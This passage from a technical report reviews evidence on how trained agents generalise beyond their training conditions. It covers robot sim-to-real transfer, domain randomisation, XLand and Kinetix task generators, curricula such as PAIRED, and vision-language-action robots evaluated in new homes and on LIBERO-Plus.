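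Their results also show how quickly hand-tuned settings go out of date. A policy from their earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes, but it averaged 4.0 when they ran it again after changes to the hand and its surroundings.

The Rubik's cube was the harder test. A standard program computed the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out by rotating the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. Cameras tracked the cube's position, a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and in most tests sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble of 26 quarter-turns and 17 flips, which is as hard as undoing it. The table gives the results of ten trials per policy.

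| Policy | Mean moves completed | Success at 15 rotations | Success at 26 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months of training | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, best policy | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Best policy, face angles from cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The success rate at 26 rotations comes from two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Almost every scramble needs fewer than 26 rotations. Single moves can be reliable even when the success rate over a long sequence is low. If each of the 43 moves had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 96% would give 20% overall.

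Training the policy used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, collected over several months while the researchers kept improving the simulator. They modelled the hand's tendons in more detail because the simulated fingers bent differently from the real ones, and this improved performance significantly. Randomisation therefore supplemented careful modelling of the hand rather than replacing it. For the cube, they used only a rough model and relied much more on wide randomisation ranges.

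Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the hand in ways not included in its training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still completed several rotations and flips under all these conditions. Tying fingers together changes a factor that training did not vary, so this is some evidence of robustness to a far shift. But they did not count successes, so we don't know how much the disturbances reduced performance.

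### Which visual factors matter

Vision models trained in simulation without randomisation can fail completely on real pictures. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to estimate the cube's orientation from simulated pictures. Without randomisation, its error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real pictures. Randomisation raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real pictures to 7.8 degrees.

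*Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation* (Garcia, Strudel and colleagues, 2023) tested which visual factors affect transfer from simulation to a real robot. The researchers used a six-jointed arm with two cameras and seven tasks, including stacking cubes, fitting a nut over a post and straightening a rope. For each task, they trained a policy to imitate 2,000 or 4,000 simulated demonstrations, then tested it 20 times on the real arm.

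With ordinary image augmentation alone, which shifts each picture slightly and changes its brightness and colour, the policies failed all 140 attempts. When Garcia and colleagues also varied the textures of the robot, table, wall and floor, the average rose to 11.3 successes in 20 attempts per task. Varying the lighting and object colours as well raised it to 14.0. They report that adding small changes in camera position, angle and field of view raised it to 18.6, but their counts for the seven tasks add up to 125 successes in 140 attempts, an average of 17.9.

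The researchers added the factors in a fixed order, so each increase depends on which factors were already included. They also added lighting and colour together, so the robot trials can't separate their effects. A test in which a network had to locate three cubes in real photographs suggests that colour mattered more. Varying textures cut the network's error from 7.6 to 2.5 centimetres, adding lighting left it about the same, and adding object colours cut it to 1.6.

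Garcia and colleagues also used this test to choose the randomisation ranges, so they did not have to retrain a policy for every setting. The test showed that too much variation can hurt performance. The network relies on colour to tell the cubes apart, and a large random change can make a red cube look like a yellow one. Designers can vary the table's texture freely because the task never depends on it, but they need a narrower range for factors that carry information about the task.

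They also compared randomised simulation with real data. One stacking policy learned from 2,000 simulated demonstrations and another from 150 real ones, which took about four and a half hours to collect. Both succeeded in all 20 attempts under the original conditions. With a patterned tablecloth, the simulation-trained policy still succeeded every time, but the policy trained on real data succeeded only once. The table surface had not varied in the real demonstrations, whereas the simulation-trained policy had seen more than a thousand textures.

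Most of the simulation-trained policy's overall advantage comes from the tablecloth condition. Over all six conditions, it averaged 17.3 successes out of 20 and the other policy averaged 13.2, but excluding the tablecloth condition, the averages are 16.8 and 15.6. When the researchers moved the cameras, the simulation-trained policy succeeded only 11 times, although it had trained with small camera movements, and the other policy succeeded only 8 times.

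### Random forces in place of physical parameters

Valassakis and colleagues compared dynamics randomisation with a much simpler method, which keeps the simulator's physical parameters fixed and applies small random forces to the moving parts at every step. These forces average to zero, and the designer sets only 7 to 13 ranges. Tuning these ranges took a few hours, whereas randomising the parameters took several days.

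They gave their arm three tasks: reaching a point, pushing a puck to a target, and tilting a plate to slide an object to a target. They ran each policy on the real arm 21 times for each of the first two tasks and 7 times for the third. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Variation in simulation | Memory | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 19 | 19 | 0 |
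| | Yes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Physical parameters, delays and noise | No | 62 | 33 | 0 |
| | Yes | 14 | 33 | 0 |
| Random forces | No | 86 | 81 | 14 |
| | Yes | 10 | 38 | 0 |
| Random forces, delays and sensor noise | No | 71 | 38 | 0 |
| | Yes | 29 | 14 | 0 |

Random forces did best on all three tasks, though in sliding that meant one success in seven attempts. In pushing, part of the difference arose before transfer. The memoryless policy with randomised parameters succeeded in 55% of attempts in its own simulator, compared with 100% for the policy with random forces. This suggests that the hand-set ranges made the task too hard to learn properly. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did at least as well for much less work, because a breakdown by average return gave no clear winner.

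A policy reacts to the positions of the arm and the puck, whatever caused those positions. Suppose the real table has a slight slope that the simulator lacks, so the puck drifts a little at each step. In training, random forces pushed the simulated puck off course by similar amounts, and the policy learned to correct this. Random forces can therefore substitute for many effects missing from the simulator, as long as those effects act like a modest push that the policy can observe and correct. They substitute poorly for a long delay, a moved camera or a control with its sign reversed, because the policy's usual correction would then come too late or go the wrong way.

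Akkaya and colleagues used a similar idea alongside their parameter ranges. They disturbed the simulation with untrained random networks to capture physical effects they had not modelled.

### When memory helps

On the Sawyer arm, policies with memory usually did worse than those without. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds may have been too short for the policies to learn about their environment, or that the networks with memory needed more tuning. Short episodes can't be the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues trained a recurrent controller on four-second episodes and it still transferred well.

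The Rubik's cube policy used its memory. In 10,000 simulated trials made up only of flips, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the next flip took longer and the times then fell again. They also trained small networks to predict physical properties from the memory. Within ten seconds of the policy starting to handle the cube, these networks predicted whether it was larger than average with over 80% accuracy. For mass, their accuracy was only 50–60% (guessing gives 50%), perhaps because mass matters less for slow, careful flips.

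Disabling a random joint midway through a simulated trial caused a jump in failures, which then gradually became rarer. The policy never again performed as well as it did with an intact hand, and it did slightly worse than when the joint was broken from the start. One explanation Akkaya and colleagues propose is that its memory had already converged on a description of the working hand.

Memory can help with an unmodelled effect if that effect resembles something the simulator varied. A sticky cube, for example, may respond to the fingers much as a cube with more friction would, so a policy that treats the stickiness as extra friction may still act correctly, even though it has the cause wrong. Treating an unmodelled effect as a familiar one fails when the two require different actions, as with the reversed control in the guessing game.

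In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) compared simulated robot arms trained with and without visual randomisation, and found signs that memory matters for this kind of randomisation too. The agents trained with randomisation relied more on recurrent processing, but they also needed more training and could still overfit.

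### Walking on ground that the simulator lacked

Legged robots provide some of the best evidence that a policy can cope with unmodelled effects. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for the four-legged ANYmal robot entirely in simulation. The controller used no cameras, only a stream of readings from the robot's joints and body. The real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which was in its training.

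*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) made the adaptation explicit. In simulation, one network compresses the true friction, load, motor strength and other properties into a short code, and the walking policy learns to use this code. A real robot has no access to the true values, so a second network learns to estimate the code from the robot's recent states and actions. The simulator had no sand, so the second network can't identify it, but it may produce a code for some other condition that calls for a similar way of walking.

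Training did not vary mud or snow, so these are far shifts by this report's definition, but they may be unusually easy ones. A walking robot gets new information with every step and can often recover from a slip, whereas a robot hand cannot recover a cube it has dropped. Soft ground also disturbs the legs in ways that partly resemble the effects of the uneven and slippery ground used in training.

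### What still goes wrong on hardware

Effects missing from the simulator remain a common cause of failure. In Garcia and colleagues' assembly task, the gripper sometimes picked up the nut by the end of its handle, and the nut then swung round under its own weight. This never happened in the simulator because its model of friction was too crude. In another failure, a cube turned 90 degrees while the arm was pushing it. The policy had not encountered this in training, and the gripper continued to the target without the cube.

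Too much variation can also make a policy cautious. A policy without memory is safest making small movements that it can correct later. In the sliding task of Valassakis and colleagues, the memoryless policy trained with randomised parameters never dropped the object off the plate, but never brought it to the target either. The policy trained with random forces alone succeeded once in seven attempts and dropped the object in four. Which policy is better depends on how much harm a fall would do.

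Recent work starts from large pretrained models, but the coverage of the simulated data still matters. *Zero-HLM* (2026) fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot model, for tasks in which a humanoid walks to objects and moves them. Under the original conditions, models trained on 100 simulated or 100 real demonstrations had similar success rates on the real robot (43.3% and 46.7%). The researchers then changed the robot's starting position, the location on the table, or the objects and goals. Across five such settings, a model trained on a larger and more varied simulated set succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with 23% for the model trained on 100 real demonstrations.

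The larger set had 800 demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't separate variety from quantity. The simulated data also deliberately covered a wider set of configurations, so some of the test changes were probably close to new samples from that model's training distribution, while they lay outside what the real demonstrations covered. Such wide coverage is easier to get in simulation, which is a practical advantage, but the result doesn't show that the model copes better with changes that neither data set contains. Combining the two sources may work better than using either alone. *Physical AI* describes a project that trained on real and simulated data together and raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%.

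### Variation aimed at observed failures

More variation doesn't always give a robot the experience it lacks. In *Fail2Progress*, Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025) study a model that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, for example that moving a cup will also move the capsules in it. A planner uses these predictions to organise a table. When a prediction is wrong, the method builds simulated scenes that resemble the failure, chooses actions whose predicted results are most uncertain, and retrains the model on the outcomes.

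In simulated tests, the model succeeded in 11% of attempts before retraining. Adding 2,000 more examples of the original kind to its 40,000 raised this only to 16%. Retraining on data made by randomising the objects and scenes around the failure, with the action held fixed, raised it to 48%, and the full method raised it to 86% with 20 new examples. The gap between randomisation and the full method widened with more objects on the table. With three objects, randomisation succeeded in 59% of attempts and the full method in 90%. With seven, the rates were 36% and 82%.

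The randomised data kept the action fixed while the full method varied it, so the difference in results may come partly from the choice of actions. Huang and colleagues also see domain randomisation as a remedy for a different problem, in which the simulator and the real robot respond differently to the same action. Their method corrects wrong predictions that the simulator could have exposed, but not errors in the simulator itself. On the real robot it succeeded about 80% of the time, with ten trials for each number of objects. It needs a failure to learn from, which is acceptable when a robot misplaces a cup but not when the first failure is dangerous.

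### One policy for one task

None of the studies that trained policies from scratch tested a policy on a task it had not trained on. Akkaya and colleagues trained separate policies for the block and the cube, although both tasks used the same hand. Garcia and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of their seven tasks. The same visual randomisation ranges worked for all seven, including the rope task, so a designer could reuse them, but this is not evidence that the stacking policy could straighten a rope.

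The trials therefore cover new draws from the training ranges, some values outside those ranges and a few factors that training did not vary, but not new task families. Wider ranges would not add any. Varying the size, weight and friction of a cube gives the hand practice with many cubes, but no experience of turning a key or unscrewing a lid. The designer has to vary the task itself to provide that experience in simulation.

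## Training on very large generated sets of tasks

A program that randomises the friction of a cube can also randomise what the agent has to do with the cube. If it varies goals and rules between training tasks, as well as physics and appearance, many tasks with unfamiliar goals fall within the training distribution. For an agent that has practised hundreds of thousands of goals such as "put the purple sphere near the black pyramid", another goal of this sort may be no harder than a new friction value was for the robot arm of Peng and colleagues.

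People disagree about whether enough breadth would make every task of practical interest a near shift. Sceptics would argue that every generator has a *grammar*, a fixed set of parts and rules for combining them, so a broader generator moves the boundary between near and far shifts but never removes it. To judge who is right, we need to know whether the test tasks came from the generator, from a person using the generator's parts, or from somewhere else.

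### How to build a space of tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D environment made at DeepMind. Each task combines a world, a game and, usually, other players. The world is a grid of floors and ramps with movable objects in three colours and four shapes. The game gives each player a goal made of simple statements about the world, such as "I am holding a yellow sphere" or "my opponent is near the black cube". The generator joins statements with "and" to form an option, and options with "or" to form a goal. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is "I see my opponent" and the hider's is "my opponent does not see me".

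The agent sees the world in first person and receives its goal in coded form. It earns a reward of 1 for each time step when its goal is true, up to 900 in a two-minute episode. The controls and the physics stay the same in every task.

A goal consists of three options, each made up of three statements, and there are about 200 possible statements. This allows more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. A world of nine by nine tiles can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games, a tiny fraction of the total.

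*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind paper, also varied the rules by adding "production rules" to XLand. One such rule replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come near each other. The generator can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to discover it by experiment. This version allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the single-player agent, called AdA, trained on a pool of 25 billion.

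*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) takes almost the opposite approach. The goal in its two-dimensional tasks is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The generator varies the machinery, which it assembles from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. A level may be a car, a catapult or a pinball table, and the same agent has to operate all of them.

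### Choosing which tasks to train on

Most tasks drawn at random from a very large generated set teach the agent little because they are trivial or impossible. A *curriculum* selects tasks to suit the agent's current ability and updates the selection as the agent improves.

One way to select them is by regret, the agent's shortfall from the best policy for a level. Nobody knows the best policy for a newly generated level, so PAIRED, a method from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimates regret with the help of a second agent. An adversary builds a level by placing, for example, the walls and the goal of a maze. The agent being trained, the protagonist, attempts the level several times, and so does another agent, the antagonist. The estimate is

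$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}(\theta)=\max_{\tau^A}U^{\theta}(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U^{\theta}(\tau^P)\big]$$

where θ describes the level, τᴬ and τᴾ are attempts by the antagonist and the protagonist, and U is the return of an attempt. The formula therefore subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for increasing this number and the protagonist for reducing it.

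Suppose the adversary can build four levels, with these invented returns:

| Level | Protagonist's average | Antagonist's best | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal behind one wall | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Long maze | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failures would do equally well with the long maze and the walled-in goal, even though no agent can solve the latter. Under PAIRED, the adversary gets the most reward from the single wall, the easiest level that the protagonist usually fails. Once the protagonist matches the antagonist's average return of 0.8 there, that level's regret falls to zero and the long maze gives the adversary the most reward.

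The estimated regret is zero for a level that is solvable but too hard for both agents, just as it is for an impossible level. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist learns a minimax-regret policy if the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible. They acknowledge that training may not converge.

Prioritized Level Replay selects training levels without needing an adversary to build them. The version that Bauer and colleagues adapted keeps a fixed-size archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. From time to time it draws a new task at random and estimates its regret. If the new task scores higher than the lowest-scoring task in the archive, it replaces that task. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, also makes small changes to useful levels,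 such as moving a wall, and keeps each changed level if its regret is still high. Many small edits can add up to a complicated level that random drawing would almost never produce.

Other curricula use simpler tests. Stooke and colleagues accept a task only if a policy that acts at random does badly on it, and the agent reliably beats that policy but rarely scores very high. Kinetix agents train on levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, about 0.05 for one it solves 5% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves.

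In XLand, performance fell by about 65% when Stooke and colleagues removed task selection from an otherwise unchanged training run. AdA also did much better with Prioritized Level Replay than with uniform sampling. In Kinetix, however, Matthews and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that neither Prioritized Level Replay nor ACCEL improved on random sampling. It isn't clear why, because the XLand and Kinetix experiments differed in their agents, tasks and amount of training.

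### New tasks from the same generator

The main XLand test set has 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven sets of other players, for a total of 11,746 tasks, all excluded from training. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of these tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and concluded that people could not solve them either, because they required, for example, making an opponent hold an object.

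An agent needs only one rewarded step out of 900 to earn "some reward". A better measure is its score relative to a reference based on the best agents trained so far. The agent's median score was 112% of the reference, and it scored at least 82% on nine-tenths of the test games. A score above 100% means the agent beat the reference, which may still be far from the best possible score.

This result partly supports the optimist. The agent never played the test games in training, so by an everyday standard they are new tasks. But each game combines familiar statements in a new way, and it is still a draw from the generator that produced the training games.

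AdA's tasks are harder in one respect, because the agent often cannot know a hidden rule on its first attempt. It therefore plays the same task for several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Its weights stay fixed throughout.

For example, suppose the goal is to hold a purple cube, which appears only when the agent brings together the right two of three objects. There are three possible pairs, and a wrong pair disappears, so the agent gets one attempt per trial. An agent that forgets earlier trials has a 1/3 chance of success in each trial. An agent that remembers the results has a 1/3 chance in the first trial, 2/3 in the second and certain success in the third.

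Extra trials improved AdA's score on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks from the training distribution, and the second trial helped most. Networks that could look back over stored observations adapted in these tasks, but ordinary recurrent networks failed to.

Increasing the number of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also improved scores, especially on the tasks where scores were lowest, and the larger of two networks benefited more. However, AdA agents trained with at most six trials kept improving up to 13 trials and then stopped. Training with up to 24 trials extended the improvement further.

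### Tasks that people built from the same parts

A generator may be able to produce a task but almost never do so. Suppose it places 20 blocks at random in a 10-by-10 room. The chance that ten of them fill one particular row, forming a wall, is about one in 94 million. This wall is inside the training distribution, but an agent trained on random rooms is very unlikely to see it.

Dennis and colleagues tested this with mazes designed by a person. Each method had 50 attempts at each maze, ten from each of five training runs. In a maze called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts, agents trained against an adversary that only minimised their return in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomisation in none. In a harder maze the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. Agents from all three methods did well on levels with randomly placed blocks, even though the number of blocks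 was outside the training range. These levels were much easier than unlikely arrangements of familiar parts, so whether a level was inside or outside the range didn't by itself determine how hard it was. PAIRED helped because its adversary built structured levels more often, but its agents still failed most attempts at the harder maze.

XLand included 42 hand-designed tasks, such as capture the flag, hide and seek, and king of the hill. The agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900, at least 65% of what an ideal policy could earn. Its behaviour was often sensible. When the task was to keep a ball from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it, the agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked it with its body.

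Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved over repeated trials, AdA at least as steeply as the humans, though the humans reported lag that may have lowered their scores. AdA solved a few tasks that the humans could not, probably because those tasks needed precise control. It failed a few that humans could solve, such as one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. In early tests, human demonstrations worked very well on some tasks but did not overcome failures of this kind.

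The 74 hand-made levels in Kinetix are an especially clear test because, according to Matthews and colleagues, the generator could in principle produce all of them. After five billion steps of training on random levels, the agent solved most of the small hand-made levels and fewer of the medium ones, and it improved only slowly and unevenly on the largest. The researchers suggest that random levels with many parts are more often unsolvable, so fewer of them are useful for training.

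Another test had the agent steer unfamiliar bodies towards a target. It did very well with a hand-designed car. With 2,000 randomly assembled bodies of three shapes each, it moved in the right direction on the whole, but less consistently.

These results count against the strongest version of the optimistic view. Every Kinetix test level lies within the training distribution, but many were still too hard for the agent. To cover a task, an agent needs enough training on similar tasks, and the amount needed probably grows quickly with the number of parts in the task.

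### Situations the generator could not produce

XLand's generator always provides a ramp to each upper floor that the player needs to reach. Stooke and colleagues built a world that training could not have contained, with the target object on an upper floor and no ramp to it. The agent searched for a way up and then began throwing objects around. One slab landed with its edge on the upper floor. The agent used a gadget that freezes objects for a few seconds to hold the slab in place, walked up it and reached the target. This is one illustrated episode, and the researchers note that the throwing may have been a general habit rather than a search for a ramp.

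It also coped when its goal changed partway through an episode, although this had never happened in training. On 500 simple tasks, it scored almost the same after the change as an agent that had started afresh with the new goal.

The agent failed under other changes. In one world, it had to build a bridge across a chasm to reach its target, but it fell in and stayed there. No training world had a place that the player could not leave. The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps in succession. In another task, the other player followed the agent around, and the agent could have earned reward by leading that player to a certain floor, but it never did.

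The successes are probably easier because the agent can recover from mistakes in those tasks. It can throw a slab many times, and a habit of moving objects around is useful in many training worlds. In the chasm task, the first mistake effectively ends the episode, as in Chen and colleagues' counterexample with the row of doors. Training on a broad range of tasks gave the agent general habits that sometimes work outside the grammar, but it did not make the agent cautious about a danger that no training world contained.

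### Commercial games and generated worlds

Tests on tasks from outside the generator are rarer. *SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, describes an agent that gets its breadth from existing games and a pretrained model. The team further trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a model that handles text and images, on a mixture of ordinary pretraining data and gameplay, mostly recorded from human players. The training environments included seven commercial games, among them No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. The agent sees the screen and sends keyboard and mouse commands, as a human player would.

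Starting a training game from a new saved position is a modest test of generalisation, because the menus, maps and items stay the same. The team therefore also held out whole games from training, including ASKA, a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft. In Minecraft, the agent attempts 50 fighting, mining and crafting tasks, each from 15 starting configurations. The team reports robust generalisation to new environments and large gains over the first SIMA agent, which had no Gemini model at its core.

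ASKA has different rules, menus and graphics from the training games, so it is a new task family by the definition used here. It is still fairly similar to them, because it also involves gathering resources, using tools and building, and is also controlled with a keyboard and mouse. The developers released an early version in June 2024, so Gemini's training data may have included some material about it. The training data certainly included material about Minecraft, and the team chose that game partly to see whether the agent could turn what Gemini already knew about it into actions.

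The team also placed the agent in worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a text description or an image. These photorealistic streets and landscapes look nothing like the training games, and no earlier data set contains them because Genie creates them on demand. The team assessed behaviour only qualitatively in these worlds and in The Gunk, a story-driven game about cleaning up a planet. The trials therefore show that the agent can act in such places, but not how often it succeeds.

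SIMA 2 can also practise in a new world, where Gemini proposes tasks and scores the attempts, but any improvement from this practice isn't zero-shot transfer.

The results suggest that an agent can transfer to games outside its training set. They don't isolate the effect of training on many games, because Gemini had already learned about objects, tools and language from other data. The team contrasts this kind of agent with earlier ones that learned from scratch and failed in unfamiliar settings.

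### Whether more breadth removes the boundary

A large number of tasks doesn't make a training set broad. A simulator that varies only friction contains infinitely many tasks, but they differ in only one respect. XLand's 10³⁷ games come from recombining about 200 statements. Matthews and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how their example Kinetix levels could be represented in XLand, where all players have the same kind of body. Kinetix is two-dimensional and the agent can see everything, so it can't include XLand's tasks of searching for hidden objects. An agent could train indefinitely in either environment without meeting a typical task from the other.

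Designers can extend the grammar, but someone first has to notice what is missing. Production rules extended XLand's grammar, and adding chasms to the generator would probably teach the agent to avoid them. Automatic curricula don't remove the need for someone to notice the gap, because they choose only among tasks that the generator can express. Stooke and colleagues describe their learning process as limited by the expressivity of the environment space and of the agent's network.

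World models such as Genie 3 might weaken this objection, because nobody has to list their parts by hand. But their variety comes from their training data, so the boundary may just become harder to locate. A generated kitchen can look right while its cupboards behave wrongly, and an agent trained there would learn the wrong behaviour.

The evidence so far supports the sceptic's view that a boundary remains, but the boundary is less sharp than the word "grammar" suggests, since agents sometimes succeed on tasks outside it and often fail on tasks well inside it. The optimistic claim about every practical task remains largely untested, because most of the test tasks in these studies came from the generator or were built from its parts.

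Broad training may be more useful as a starting point for further learning. Stooke and colleagues trained their agent for another 30 minutes on each of several hand-written tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9%. During the further training, the pretrained agent also learned to lead the other player to the target floor.

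One level in Kinetix requires a car to back away from its target to gain speed for a jump. An agent trained only on that level never reached the target in a billion steps. A general agent, trained on a broad range of levels, succeeded about 5% of the time without having seen this one. Those successes gave it enough reward to learn from, and a little further training made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that this was exceptional, happening on only 2 of the 74 levels. Further training usually worked better from the general agent than from scratch, including on two walking and hopping levels that the general agent could not solve at first, but it was slower on one level with thrusters and large obstacles.

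## Robots and driverless cars in places they were not trained in

Unlike generated kitchens, real ones have drawers, dishes and lighting that vary in ways no researcher listed beforehand, though most of the differences are small. Evidence on how agents cope with real places comes from two sources. Robotics researchers put robots in rooms that were not in the training data and measure how much of a job they complete. Driverless-car companies run a service on public roads, and outsiders learn about the failures from recall reports, accident investigators and the news.

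Researchers testing a robot know which homes they have training data from, and they can repeat a task as often as their budget allows. Driverless cars travel an enormous number of miles, but no one plans the situations they meet on the road. Only the company that develops a car knows what its system was trained on, and it rarely publishes how often its cars handled a given situation correctly.

For a household robot trained in a hundred homes, one more home is close to another sample from the training distribution. A kind of object it has never handled is usually a bigger shift. A job that none of its demonstrations show, such as loading an air fryer, is a new task family.

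### Models that turn pictures and instructions into movements

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, begins as a model trained on pictures and text from the web. Its developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, so that it outputs motor commands as well as words. Most of this training is imitation learning, in which the model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", and learns to predict the demonstrator's next movements.

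Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that makes this prediction in two stages:

$$\pi(a,\hat{\ell}\mid o,\ell)=\pi(\hat{\ell}\mid o,\ell)\,\pi(a\mid o,\hat{\ell})$$

Here o is what the robot senses and ℓ is the instruction. The model first writes a subtask ℓ̂, such as "pick up the plate". It then produces a, the next 50 motor commands, which cover one second. The second factor does not contain ℓ, so once the model has chosen a subtask, the movement depends only on that subtask and on what the robot senses. Different kinds of data can therefore improve different stages. A captioned photograph contains no movements but can help the model decide which object is the plate, while a recording of another robot's arm shows how to grasp a plate.

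Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from about 100 homes, made with wheeled, two-armed robots like those they tested. These recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from stationary robot arms in other homes, laboratory robots, descriptions of subtasks, and the web.

### New homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes and in a set of mock kitchens and bedrooms, none of which were in its training data. The main tasks were putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. The training data included all four tasks, so only the rooms and the particular objects were new. *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, states that the aim was to work in new settings, not to acquire new skills.

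The robot completed much of the work in every home, but the scores are easy to misread because they give credit for partial progress. In the drawer task, it earns one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer. A robot that gets stuck after the first two steps scores 50%, although the item is not in the drawer.

To measure the effect of variety, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version trained on the same number of distinct examples, so those with more locations had fewer examples from each. Average performance in the mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version performed about as well on average as a control model that had also trained on data from the test homes, so for these tasks the generalisation gap due to the new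 place had nearly disappeared.

The training data came from more than 104 homes, however, because all these versions had first trained on data from other robots, including stationary arms in many homes. When Black and colleagues trained a model only on the recordings from the 104 locations, it performed much worse. So did a model trained directly on the test homes without the other data, so familiarity with the place did not make up for a narrow training set.

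Some of the remaining failures came from details of the new homes, such as unfamiliar drawer handles or cabinets that were hard to open. Others had little to do with the homes being new. The robot's arm sometimes hid the spill it was meant to wipe, and the model would sometimes needlessly open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

### Variety counts for more than repetition

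Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, looked for a formula that relates success in new surroundings to the variety of the training data. They fitted a power law,

$$Y=\beta X^{\alpha}$$

where X is the number of training environments, objects or environment-object pairs, and Y is how far the policy falls short of a perfect score. The exponent α is negative, so more variety means a smaller shortfall. If α were −0.5, for example, four times as many environments would halve the shortfall, and raising the score from 0.90 to 0.99 would take a hundred times as many.

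The power law fitted approximately for all three measures of variety. With the environments and objects held fixed, Lin and colleagues found no clear power law for the number of demonstrations. This agrees with the CoinRun results, where agents needed more levels, not just more play. When collecting robot data, visiting another home is probably better than recording the same kitchen again.

Lin and colleagues also used their fit to predict that a normalised score of 0.99 on a task called Mouse Arrangement, in new environments with new objects, would take 1,191 training pairs. That is a long extrapolation from six data points. The formula also assumes that enough variety can remove every error, because six points were too few to estimate how much error would remain. If 2% of attempts fail because the gripper slips, whatever the surroundings, adding more environments will not bring the score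 to 0.99.

### A robot that has only seen one camera position

Many VLAs are trained on much narrower data than this. Researchers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. The best models now succeed in more than 95% of attempts, but the standard test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% mostly reflect memorised responses to the training scenes rather than an understanding of the instructions.

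The *LIBERO-Plus* benchmark (Fei and colleagues, 2025) keeps the LIBERO tasks but changes one of seven things, such as the camera's viewpoint or the wording of the instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent after each kind of change. The results for the older models, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, come from *LIBERO-Plus*. Those for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026), and those in the last column come from *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces the model of that name.

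| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5 | 31.9 | 60.8 | 96.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 86.8 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Sensor noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | Not given | Not given |
| Layout of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 | Not given | 58.4 |
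| All changes | 15.6 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 87.8 |

ABot-M0, which had no extra training for these changes, succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on standard LIBERO. Its success rate fell by about 36 percentage points with a new starting position, about 31 with a new camera viewpoint, 13 with new wording, 3 with a new background and 2 with new lighting. As *RoboSeed* points out, the categories differ in difficulty, so the drops don't establish what caused them.

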